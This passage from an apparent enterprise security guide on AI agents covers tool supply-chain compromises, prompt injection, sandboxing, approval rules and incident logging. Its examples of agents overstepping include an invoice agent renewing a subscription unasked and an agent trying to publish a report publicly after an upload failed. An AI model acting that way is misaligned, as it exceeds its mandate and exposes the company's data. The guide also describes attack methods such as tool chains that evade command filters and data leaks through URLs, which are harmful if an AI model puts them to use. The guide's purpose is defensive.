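2. A planted instruction in a report's title could therefore run an attacker's commands. The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials.
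3. The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
4. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0. Its only change, apart from the version number, was a line that also installed OpenClaw.

The bad version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites the security firm StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads and reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline considers the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low. That rating seems fair for the damage done, but it greatly understates the risk, because the same line could have installed anything, and companies search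 their laptops for exactly this kind of unrequested agent.

In October 2026, the official Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, carried a more serious payload. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the malicious version sent out details of the computer and added a key for remote login. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it also tried to open a connection through which the attacker could reach the machine. Checking the name on the listing would not have revealed the problem, because the extension was the official one.

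### A breached vendor

Vendors that connect to a company's mail or customer records hold access tokens for those systems, and anyone who steals the tokens can access the data directly. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

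Companies had bought Drift, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was breached in 2026 through a vendor it had never hired. Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai, a small AI company, around February. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its AI office tools with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

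According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables, except those marked as sensitive. Vercel first notified what it called a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October without giving a total in its bulletin.

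A supplier questionnaire might have caught a weakness at Salesloft, but a company wouldn't send one to a firm that isn't its supplier. For cases like Vercel's, the useful control is to stop employees from approving outside apps themselves, as Huntress recommended after its OpenClaw search. Short-lived tokens, covered earlier, give a thief less time to use them. A company should also cancel the tokens itself when a vendor closes a product or reports a breach. Context.ai detected the intrusion in March and informed one customer, but learned only in April that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens as well.

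### How many public tools are malicious or flawed

Published figures range from well under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because the studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in 31,132 skills, and later papers cite its result as 26.1%. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so this figure can't be compared with a count of malicious skills.

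| Study | What it examined | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Confirmed by running them and by manual review. Probably too low, because skills that matched no suspicious pattern were never run |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | 338 malicious or suspicious (5.4%) | Verdicts from AI models, only partly checked by people |
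| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability | Flaws, whatever the author intended |
| Kraishan | 14,353 tool servers | About 7.6% with a serious weakness | Estimated after correcting for false alarms. The uncorrected figure was 11.1% |

Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% also includes hacking tools that their developers openly labeled as such. These make up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat. A company may still want to keep them off its laptops, but they aren't designed to trick employees.

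*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, including some that installed malware or stole data. This is a minimum, because the reviewers didn't have time to check everything their detectors flagged. The skills came from fewer than 76 attackers, since attackers often upload many skills at once and republish the same one under new names.

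Benign skills can also create a lot of exposure. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample could run commands on the computer. Four in five of the skills with the highest exposure showed no sign of malicious intent, so a marketplace that removed every malicious skill would still offer many that a careful company wouldn't give access to its finance system.

Like permissions, tools on the same server can be dangerous in combination. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. An attacker can have the first tool write a forbidden command into a file, then have the second run the file. The researchers' software analysed 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of which involved chains of tools like this one. They tested 150 of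 the reports by hand and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. These checks measure how accurate the reports were and can't be used to calculate what share of servers have flaws.

Marketplaces do little to screen the tools they list. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security firm OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed tool servers, some of which used expired domains. Anyone who registers an expired domain can receive whatever agents send to it.

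### A vetting procedure

No single check would have caught all of these cases. The procedure below takes an hour or two for a simple tool and longer for one that handles money.

1. Find out who publishes it. Start from the vendor's own documentation and follow its link, because a search in a package store also returns the fakes. This would have stopped postmark-mcp, and Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) agrees that using the genuine version from GitHub was enough to avoid it. Popularity is a poor substitute. Kraishan found that a server's stars on GitHub said very little about its security, and in Pandey and colleagues' sample the more popular skills tended to carry more exposure.

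2. Work out what it can reach. For a connected service, read the permissions it requests and refuse any that the task doesn't need. This would have stopped the "Allow All" grant at Vercel. For a skill, read the whole package, because its declared permissions are unreliable. The field in which authors list tools removes approval prompts for those tools and doesn't restrict the skill to them. Of the 770 skills that used it, 457 understated what they could do.

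3. Pin the version. The company records the exact version and fingerprint it reviewed, and its computers install only that. A developer whose copy of Cline was pinned to the previous release would not have received 2.3.0.

4. Delay updates. Waiting two weeks before adopting a new release would have avoided the bad versions of both Amazon Q and Cline.

5. Review the description as well as the code. Somebody should read every instruction that the model will receive, including hidden comments and invisible characters. This would catch many of the skills that manipulate agents through text. A rule against skills that fetch instructions from outside would have stopped AIR's test.

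6. Install from an internal catalogue. The company keeps its own copies of approved tools and blocks installation from anywhere else. This would have stopped mcp-server-postgres and the fake servers on GitHub. It also stops a coding agent from installing an abandoned server that it remembers from training.

7. Re-check on change. Compare each new version with the one that passed. In postmark-mcp, the comparison would have shown a single new line with an outside email address in it. For a tool on someone else's server, software can compare the address and descriptions with the saved copies every day, and switch the tool off if they differ until a person has looked. This would have flagged the 370 servers that moved host.

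A firm where nobody can read code can't do all of this. It can still use only tools published by its existing software vendors, keep them in a short catalogue and delay updates. Tools that handle anything important should also run in a sandbox, which the next section covers, in case the review missed something.

### How long to wait before updating

A delay works because somebody else finds the problem first. The reported cases give some idea of how long that takes.

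| Case | Bad version released | Problem became public | Would 7 days have been enough? | Would 14 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 17 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | Yes, by a day | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | No | Yes |
| Cline | 17 February 2026 | Withdrawn after about 8 hours | Yes | Yes |

The Amazon Q dates come from Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. A fourteen-day delay looks like a sensible default, although it is based on only three cases, and attacks that took longer to find are less likely to be well known. The delay would still work if every company adopted it, because Koi found the postmark-mcp change with software that inspects new releases and doesn't depend on customers installing them first.

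Delaying updates also delays fixes for security flaws. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that commands hidden in a project's configuration files could run automatically in the software behind the Amazon Q plugins after the user agreed to trust the project. A company that waited two weeks to install the corrected version would have spent that time exposed to a publicly known flaw. Pinning a tool to one version is worse in this respect, because the tool stays vulnerable until somebody remembers to update it.

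A company can set separate rules for ordinary updates and security fixes. Ordinary updates wait 14 days. When a security advisory names a fixed version, someone compares it with the old one and the company installs it within a day or two. The advisory should come from the vendor's security bulletin or a public vulnerability database, because an attacker who controls a release can call it an urgent fix in the release notes. Every pinned version should also have a review date, perhaps three months away, when the owner checks for missed fixes and replaces anything its developers have abandoned.

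Pinning a plugin to a specific version only helps if the software enforces the pin correctly. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. An internal catalogue that compares fingerprints itself doesn't rely on the agent to make this check.

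### What signing and scanning cannot show

A publisher can sign a release with a private key so that anyone can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance attestation also ties the release to the version of the source code and the build run that produced it. Cline adopted attestations after its compromise. If it had used them earlier and its users' software had required them, that software would have rejected version 2.3.0, which somebody published from outside the build process with a stolen token.

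But a valid signature on a release would not have protected anyone from the other two attacks. The malicious code in Amazon Q was in the official repository and went out through the official release process, so its signature and provenance would have been genuine. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with his own key. A signature identifies the source of a release, but a company still has to decide whether to trust that source and whether an attacker has compromised it.

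Scanners examine a tool's contents, but they raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues' first scan flagged 4,287 skills, of which they confirmed 157 as malicious. In Kraishan's study, 17% of the scanner's sampled warnings about command injection were correct, compared with 93% of those about unpinned dependencies. A company could reasonably let warnings about unpinned dependencies block an installation automatically and have a person check those about command injection.

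Running a skill in a test environment catches some things that reading it misses, but covers only what the skill does in that run. Half of the skills Pandey and colleagues studied could run commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the test. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time.

Using several scanners helps less than it seems to. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that they rarely flagged the same ones. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace had labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which looks for risky agent behaviour, flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills labelled merely suspicious. The labels were also automated, so these figures don't establish which scanner was right. But a clean result from one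 scanner covers only the kind of problem it looks for, so a vendor who advertises a skill as "scanned" should be able to name the scanner and the version of the skill it examined.

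## Limiting what an agent can do and when a person must approve

A tool that passed every check can still do harm when a careless or hijacked agent calls it, so a company also needs controls that act while the agent works. These controls can go in five places.

| Where the control acts | How it works | Main cost | Threats it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Software marks, filters or rewrites outside text | Delays and false alarms | Prompt injection, poisoned memory, poisoned tool descriptions |
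| The model | The developer trains it to ignore planted orders, and the company gives it standing instructions | Repeated training, which only the developer can usually do | Prompt injection, overstepping, some requests for help with fraud |
| Each tool call | Software compares the action and its values with written rules | Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current | Hijacking, overstepping, misuse by employees, some wrong figures |
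| The machine | A sandbox limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach | Extra set-up for each new tool | Malicious tools, destructive commands, passwords left in files |
| Data leaving | Software permits only listed destinations and recipients | Some legitimate work stops | Data theft by outsiders, employees or tools |

Controls on the text and the model make harm less likely, but they work only if the model behaves as its developer hoped. Ordinary software can limit the agent's tool calls, the machine it runs on and the data it sends out, whatever the model does.

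### Marking text and training models

The simplest control on outside text is to mark it. In a method called spotlighting, software puts tags around the text or encodes it, so that the model can more easily tell it from the employee's request. Another method repeats the request after the outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such measures are easy to add to an existing agent but give no hard guarantee, because they rely on learned behaviour.

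*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these measures. The framework puts tags around each input, attaches a signature that reveals tampering, and adds security rules to the prompt. A signature could confirm that an invoice arrived unaltered, but the supplier who wrote it could still have included an instruction to the agent.

Filters remove suspicious text before the model reads it. In Goel's small experiment, filtering was the least effective measure and the slowest. It added almost 54 minutes to the running time because the agent kept retrying to work around the missing text. Checking pipeline scripts against a policy shortened it by about three and a half minutes.

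Developers can also train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them. This adds no delay when the agent runs. Neelou and colleagues object that the training is expensive, that developers have to repeat it as attacks change, and that a company renting a model can't do it. Such a company can still choose a model that resists injection well.

### Can training fix prompt injection?

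Many specialists regard prompt injection as a lasting weakness that companies have to contain. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks nobody may ever fully fix it. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that every proposed solution gives attackers a new way in, since they can copy any delimiter or claim any priority. OWASP's Ariel Fogel called injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

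OpenAI also favours containment. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company compares injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading because scams exploit human inattention, while injection exploits the way models work. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't change the case for containment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends treating anything an agent retrieves as untrusted and not allowing that content alone to authorise consequential actions.

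Named people who think training will be enough are harder to find. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls injection unsolved but offers its rule only until research makes reliable detection possible. In a comment on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, the security blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that some unnamed people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said injection could be fixed.

The best evidence for optimism comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, even without additional safeguards. But an attacker can try many times. If each email had an independent 0.09% chance of working, 1,000 emails would give the attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success.

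*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. The finding is a warning about how developers choose training examples, and doesn't show that training fails in general.

A company has to plan for attacks that get through. A well-trained model is worth choosing because it leaves fewer attacks for the other controls to stop, but the company should still limit an agent's power to what the company could survive a stranger using once.

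### Rules that check each tool call

Software can check an action proposed by a model against a set of rules before the action runs. The rules can take into account the tool being called, the values the model supplied, and the employee and agent involved. The software can then allow the call, refuse it or send it to a person. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) mentions Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy, which works this way using rules written in Cedar, an access-control language.

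The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample rule for payments. The version below restates its conditions in plainer words and adds two more at the end.

```
Allow the invoice agent to make a payment when:
    the employee is an accounts payable analyst
    and the amount is 5,000 or less
    and the supplier is on the approved list
    and the risk score is below 70
    and the payment matches an unpaid invoice and an existing order
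    and today's payments to this supplier total 5,000 or less
Otherwise: refuse, and offer the payment to a person for approval
```

If Dana, an analyst, asks the agent to pay £1,840 to an approved supplier, the payment goes through, but if the agent misreads the figure as £18,400, the rule stops it. The daily total prevents a hijacked agent from getting around the rule by splitting a large payment into small ones.

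Requiring a matching order addresses a problem that OpenAI describes, in which an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the contract is a new legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make. The rule above blocks the payment if there is no order for the renewal.

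The payment system should enforce the rule itself. If only the agent's software enforces it, another program or a command typed by the agent could reach the payment system another way. OpenAI likewise recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The employer also has to decide what happens when the rule-checking service is down. For highly capable agents, the Coalition for Secure AI requires the gateway to refuse requests in that case, with a planned fallback such as human approval.

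Writing rules by hand is slow, and Abaev and colleagues point out that nobody could list every destination an AI travel agent might legitimately look up. Rules can use patterns instead, such as allowing any address at the company's own email domain. Their own system learns its rules during a trial period, on the assumption that nothing misleading happens in that time. It can also discard rare inputs, which might be attacks or legitimate year-end payments.

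Tool-call rules are among the few controls that work against outsiders, careless agents and dishonest employees alike. But like permissions, they can't detect a wrong price in an email to the right supplier.

### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox, such as a container, separates the agent from the rest of the machine. The operating system or other software beneath the agent controls which folders the agent can open, which programs it can start and which networks it can use. OpenAI warns that the program connecting a model to its tools doesn't necessarily provide this isolation, so a buyer should ask which part of the system provides it.

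A coding agent's sandbox might contain one project folder and a test database, but not the developer's other files, saved passwords or browser sessions. In that sandbox, the PocketOS agent could not have found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a fake tool server would have had little to steal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Developers who tire of this may switch the sandbox off, so their company should supply ready-made sandboxes for common jobs.

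A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm the agent can do with the access it keeps. The invoice agent needs to read finance records and send email. If it puts the records in an email, the data moves between two permitted operations, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* notes that such a leak never crosses a sandbox boundary. A sandboxed agent can also do damage through a release pipeline that runs outside the sandbox.

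Limiting outbound traffic deals with part of this. The usual method is to block all network traffic from the agent except through a gateway that allows only a short list of destinations. The invoice agent might need only the finance system, the mail system and the model provider. The gateway must be outside the agent's control because, as OpenAI points out, an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can get around restrictions on its other tools.

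An agent can leak data by putting it in a web address that it visits. Meta suggests letting an agent visit only addresses that a trusted source returned, and none that the agent constructed itself. The mail summariser could then open a page from an approved search service but couldn't add text from the mailbox to the address. It also couldn't open most links in emails, since strangers wrote them.

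A list of permitted sites is too coarse when one site holds both private and public material. The agents that leaked screenshots posted them on GitHub, which most software companies have to permit. Anthropic's coding agent now checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before it sends anything there. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the employee to decide what to do.

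### Meta's Rule of Two

An agent needs more than one ability to turn a planted instruction into serious harm. Meta's rule therefore allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session, unless a person supervises it:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is stricter than Willison's lethal trifecta because it counts changes the agent makes as well as messages it sends out. An agent that reads outside email, opens private records and deletes files, but can't send anything out, would pass Willison's test and fail Meta's.

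Meta uses an email assistant to illustrate three ways to limit an agent. To avoid untrusted input, the assistant can read mail only from trusted senders. To keep it away from private data, it can run in a test environment that contains none. To restrict what it sends, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person can approve each message.

The invoice agent has all three properties. Even if it trusted only known suppliers, an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox could still send it instructions, and it needs finance records to reconcile invoices. The company could let the agent email only addresses in the supplier records, but text in one supplier's invoice could still make it send that supplier a rival's prices, since the supplier's address is allowed. It would be better for the company to start a new session for each supplier and give the agent access to only that supplier's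 records.

Meta lets an agent switch configurations during a session if the switch is safe. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal files. The switch must be one-way because any text an attacker planted on those web pages would still be in the model's input.

A rule that applies to one session at a time can fail when an agent keeps notes between sessions. If an agent saves text from a stranger's email on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, the company should count Tuesday's session as having property A, even if no new mail arrives.

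The Rule of Two reduces the worst consequences of prompt injection, which is all Meta claims it does. It doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user may still confirm a warning without reading it. The patch agent can access sensitive systems (B) and change them (C) but doesn't process untrusted input (A), so it satisfies the rule even when it deletes firewall logs for a malicious employee.

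### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) lets an agent keep all three properties but stops outside text from determining its actions. It develops Willison's 2023 idea of having one model plan the work and another, which has no tools, read the untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the approach with a three-line plan. Here is a version for email.

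Suppose Dana asks: "Find Bob's address in the team channel and email him that the meeting is at 3pm." The planning model might write:

```python
messages = read_channel("team")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. The planner sees Dana's request and a description of the tools. It writes the program before anyone opens the channel.
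2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the first line. It stores the messages without showing them to the planner and tags them with their source and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model, which has to return an email address. A planted order to forward the payroll has no effect on the plan, because the reader can't call tools or add a line to the program.
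4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as coming from untrusted text.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy, then allows or refuses the call.

The last step matters because a planted message could still trick the reader into returning an attacker's address. The policy then determines whether the email is sent. An example policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) allows an email to go to an address taken from untrusted text if the subject and body are trusted. Under that policy, the attacker would learn only the time of Dana's meeting. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for direct messages that forbids untrusted recipients altogether. Applied to this email, that rule would protect the meeting time but make Dana's task impossible.

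Somebody therefore has to decide what each task may release, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this as a burden of the approach. A company could write the policy once for a fixed process such as reconciling invoices. Writing one for a general assistant would be much harder because the requests keep changing.

Even with a good policy, a planted message can make a summary wrong. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the supplier agrees, pay", outside text can also influence which branch the program follows. CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the planner isn't allowed to see the email that contains the steps. It also treats the employee's request as trusted, so it offers little protection against a dishonest employee.

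### What the separation costs and what came next

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using teams of agents with five different models. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code for results it can't see, so the researchers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

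In a company, CaMeL would probably fail to complete more tasks than these figures suggest. The researchers ran it without any policies about what data could go where, and real policies would also block some legitimate tasks.

They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent sends a request to another. In their test, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and included the summary in a request to a notification agent. The summary contained planted text from the database. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

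Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the second planner never sees the data. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models, and stopped every attack in a separate benchmark. A company that has given two agents narrow tokens should check for the same problem, because a valid token doesn't make the accompanying text trustworthy.

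*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the plan runs. Suppose a policy requires the incident team to approve disconnecting any computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the plan beforehand and shows the planner which one breaks the policy, so the planner can add the missing step. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

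Agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard are harder to protect because trusted buttons and untrusted text appear in the same image. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a complete plan, with branches, in advance. It also warns that policies are difficult to apply to actions such as clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

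*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans one action at a time instead. The system hides the untrusted parts of the screen, then writes a short program that fixes which questions about those parts a separate model will answer and how the answers may be used. It finds the button it needs with the untrusted parts still hidden. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review supplies the text but can't change which box the text goes in.

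| Design | Web tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 55.12% |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% |
| CaMeL adapted for computer use | 13.17% |

The results, from 400 tasks with three models and five repetitions, show that a design can separate planning from reading with little loss, at least on these websites. But Choudhary and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks. Their case for security is a mathematical argument that assumes the software correctly identifies everything an attacker could have written.

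*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models didn't reliably label untrusted content. The paper's system hides the whole screen by default and uses fixed rules to reveal trusted parts. A mistake in those rules is more likely to stop a task than to expose the planner to untrusted content, which would be more dangerous.

Most companies can't add these designs to an agent they have bought. Neelou and colleagues consider the necessary restructuring impractical for many applications. A company that builds its own agent for payments or personnel records has more reason to make the effort, particularly if the agent's steps rarely change.

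### Human approval as a control with a failure rate

Companies often make up for weak controls by asking a person to approve each action. NIST warns that this leads to consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks too often trains people to accept requests in the same way, even when there is no attacker. Their approvals then make them look accountable for actions they never considered.

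According to figures published by Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless, so most approvals are not mistakes. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

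| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only 6 commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding routine human review to that check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results while promoting the automated check, called auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with code they own. Even if the rate were several times higher in practice, people would still miss many dangerous commands.

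Auto mode sends each tool call to a classifier, a model that decides whether the action looks dangerous. It became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It missed 11% of the commands in the study, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's distinction between enforced controls and advisory checks applies here. A classifier can assess situations that no rule covers, but it shouldn't be the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically.

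### Fewer approvals, with more to read

A person can instead approve a whole plan once. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Some of those rejections will be about style or approach, so the figure doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions this way.

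Approving a plan protects the company only if the agent has to follow it. An ordinary agent can depart from the plan after reading an invoice, and the approval won't cover what it does next. CaMeL's interpreter runs only the approved program, so plan approval works well with CaMeL. With other agents, the software should request approval again when a tool call isn't in the plan.

Another option is for the agent to ask for approval only before irreversible or high-value actions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends human approval or another extra check for high-impact or irreversible actions. OpenAI's checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. If a person had to make every such check, the invoice agent would need approval constantly. A payment rule is also an independent check, and it avoids the mistakes people make when they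 are tired.

Approval by a second person helps when the employee who made the request might be careless or dishonest. The approver has to be outside the employee's party, as the section on deliberate misuse explains, and needs enough time to review the action. This is the slowest option, so it should be required for only a few actions.

OpenAI recommends showing the person who approves an action its proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Dana would learn very little from "Allow access to the payment system?", whereas "Pay £1,840 to Northgate Paper, whose bank details changed yesterday" would give her a reason to stop. The software should take these details from the tool call and the supplier record, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary.

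### Choosing which actions need approval

The company can decide with three questions, stopping at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Does the agent's job ever require this action? If not, block it.
2. Would the company let this employee do it alone by hand? If not, a second person must approve it.
3. Can software check everything that matters, or can the company cheaply undo the action? If so, let it proceed and keep a record.

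If none of the questions settles it, the employee who made the request must approve the action. Disclosure never counts as something the company can undo. Applied to six common actions of the invoice agent, the questions give these results:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Proceeds | Software can check that the record belongs to the task and that the agent is within its daily limit |
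| Email a supplier about a price | Proceeds if the agent fills in a fixed template from the records. Otherwise, Dana approves it | Software can check a template but can't judge free text |
| Send a file to a new outside address | Dana approves it | It discloses information, and software can't tell whether the recipient should have it |
| Pay an invoice | Proceeds under the payment rule. Above the limit, a second person approves it | The company wouldn't let Dana make a large payment alone |
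| Change a supplier's bank details | Blocked | Reconciling invoices never requires it. Staff make the change by hand after phoning the supplier |
| Delete a duplicate supplier record | Proceeds if the record stays in a bin for 30 days. Permanent deletion is blocked | Somebody can restore the record |

If the agent deals with 40 suppliers a day, approving one email and one payment for each would mean 80 requests a day. Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands after far fewer requests than that. With the rules above, Dana could review any free-text emails in one batch and would otherwise see only the exceptions.

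The agent's owner should look at the refusals every few months. If people have approved several hundred requests of the same type without refusing one, the company should check whether they are reading the requests and whether the decision could be automated with a software rule.

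## Recording, detecting and responding to incidents

When an agent acts without anyone's approval, the company can check the action only afterwards, from its records. Suppose a supplier phones on Monday afternoon to say that somebody is circulating a list of what the company pays each supplier. The mail system shows that the invoice agent sent the list to an outside address at 10:06. The company then has to work out from its records why the agent sent it.

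### What an investigator has to reconstruct

An investigator needs to know who asked for the work and in what words, what the agent had read, which tool it called and with what values, which token it used, who or what allowed the action, and what changed as a result. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) adds the permissions and policy version in force at the time, since either may have changed before anyone investigates.

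An entry for the leak might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:06:12Z",
  "task": "4471",
  "step": 9,
  "requested_by": "dana",
  "request": "Reconcile Monday's invoices and email suppliers about any differences",
  "agent": "invoice-agent, version 14",
  "read_so_far": [
    { "step": 4, "item": "invoice 2207", "origin": "email from outside" },
    { "step": 8, "item": "orders-2026.csv", "origin": "finance system" }
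  ],
  "tool": "send_email, version 2.1",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "billing@northgate-accounts.example",
    "attachment": "orders-2026.csv"
  },
  "token_id": "83f2",
  "decision": "allowed by mail rule 12, version 5",
  "approved_by": null,
  "mail_system_record": "message 5520, 1 recipient, 1 attachment"
}
```

The entry already exposes one fault: rule 12 let the agent send an attachment to a new address without approval.

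The software around the model should write the entry, because a model's own account of its actions may be wrong. The last line should come from the mail system, since a malicious email tool could report a normal delivery, as postmark-mcp did. The log identifies the token by a number and omits the token itself, so that someone who steals the log can't use it. The task number links the entries from every system and agent that worked on Dana's request.

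The company should also keep a copy of any outside text the agent read, at least for a few weeks, because whoever controls a web page can change it after the attack. The company should log refused actions too, because an investigator who sees only the successful ones won't notice that the agent first tried three other ways to send the file.

Neither the agent nor the employee should be able to edit these logs. The patch agent that deleted the firewall logs could have deleted its own in the same way. Goli accepts that an agent that summarises public documents needs less recording than one that moves money. This is sensible because full records are expensive to store and contain a lot of confidential material.

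### One leak, four explanations

The same email could have gone out for four quite different reasons.

| Explanation | Dana's request | Outside text the agent had read | The tool call and the mail system's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee mistake | Asks the agent to send the file, with the wrong address | Nothing relevant | They match |
| Employee malice | Asks the agent to send the file to that address | Nothing relevant | They match |
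| Hijacked agent | Mentions neither the file nor the address | Contains the address and an instruction to send the file | They match |
| Compromised tool | Asks for an ordinary email to a supplier | Nothing relevant | The mail system shows a recipient or attachment that the call didn't include |

In the sample entry, Dana asked only for a reconciliation, and the mail system's record matches the call. If invoice 2207 contains the address and a hidden instruction, someone probably hijacked the agent. If the address appears nowhere in the request or in anything the agent read, the agent may have made it up or overstepped on its own, which is a fifth possibility.

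The table looks the same whether Dana made a mistake or acted maliciously. The log can establish that she asked for the email, but the investigator needs other evidence to judge her intent. An address one letter away from a real supplier's suggests a typing error, while a week of requests for files unrelated to her job suggests malice. The investigator also has to rule out a thief using Dana's login, by checking which device made the request and asking her where she was.

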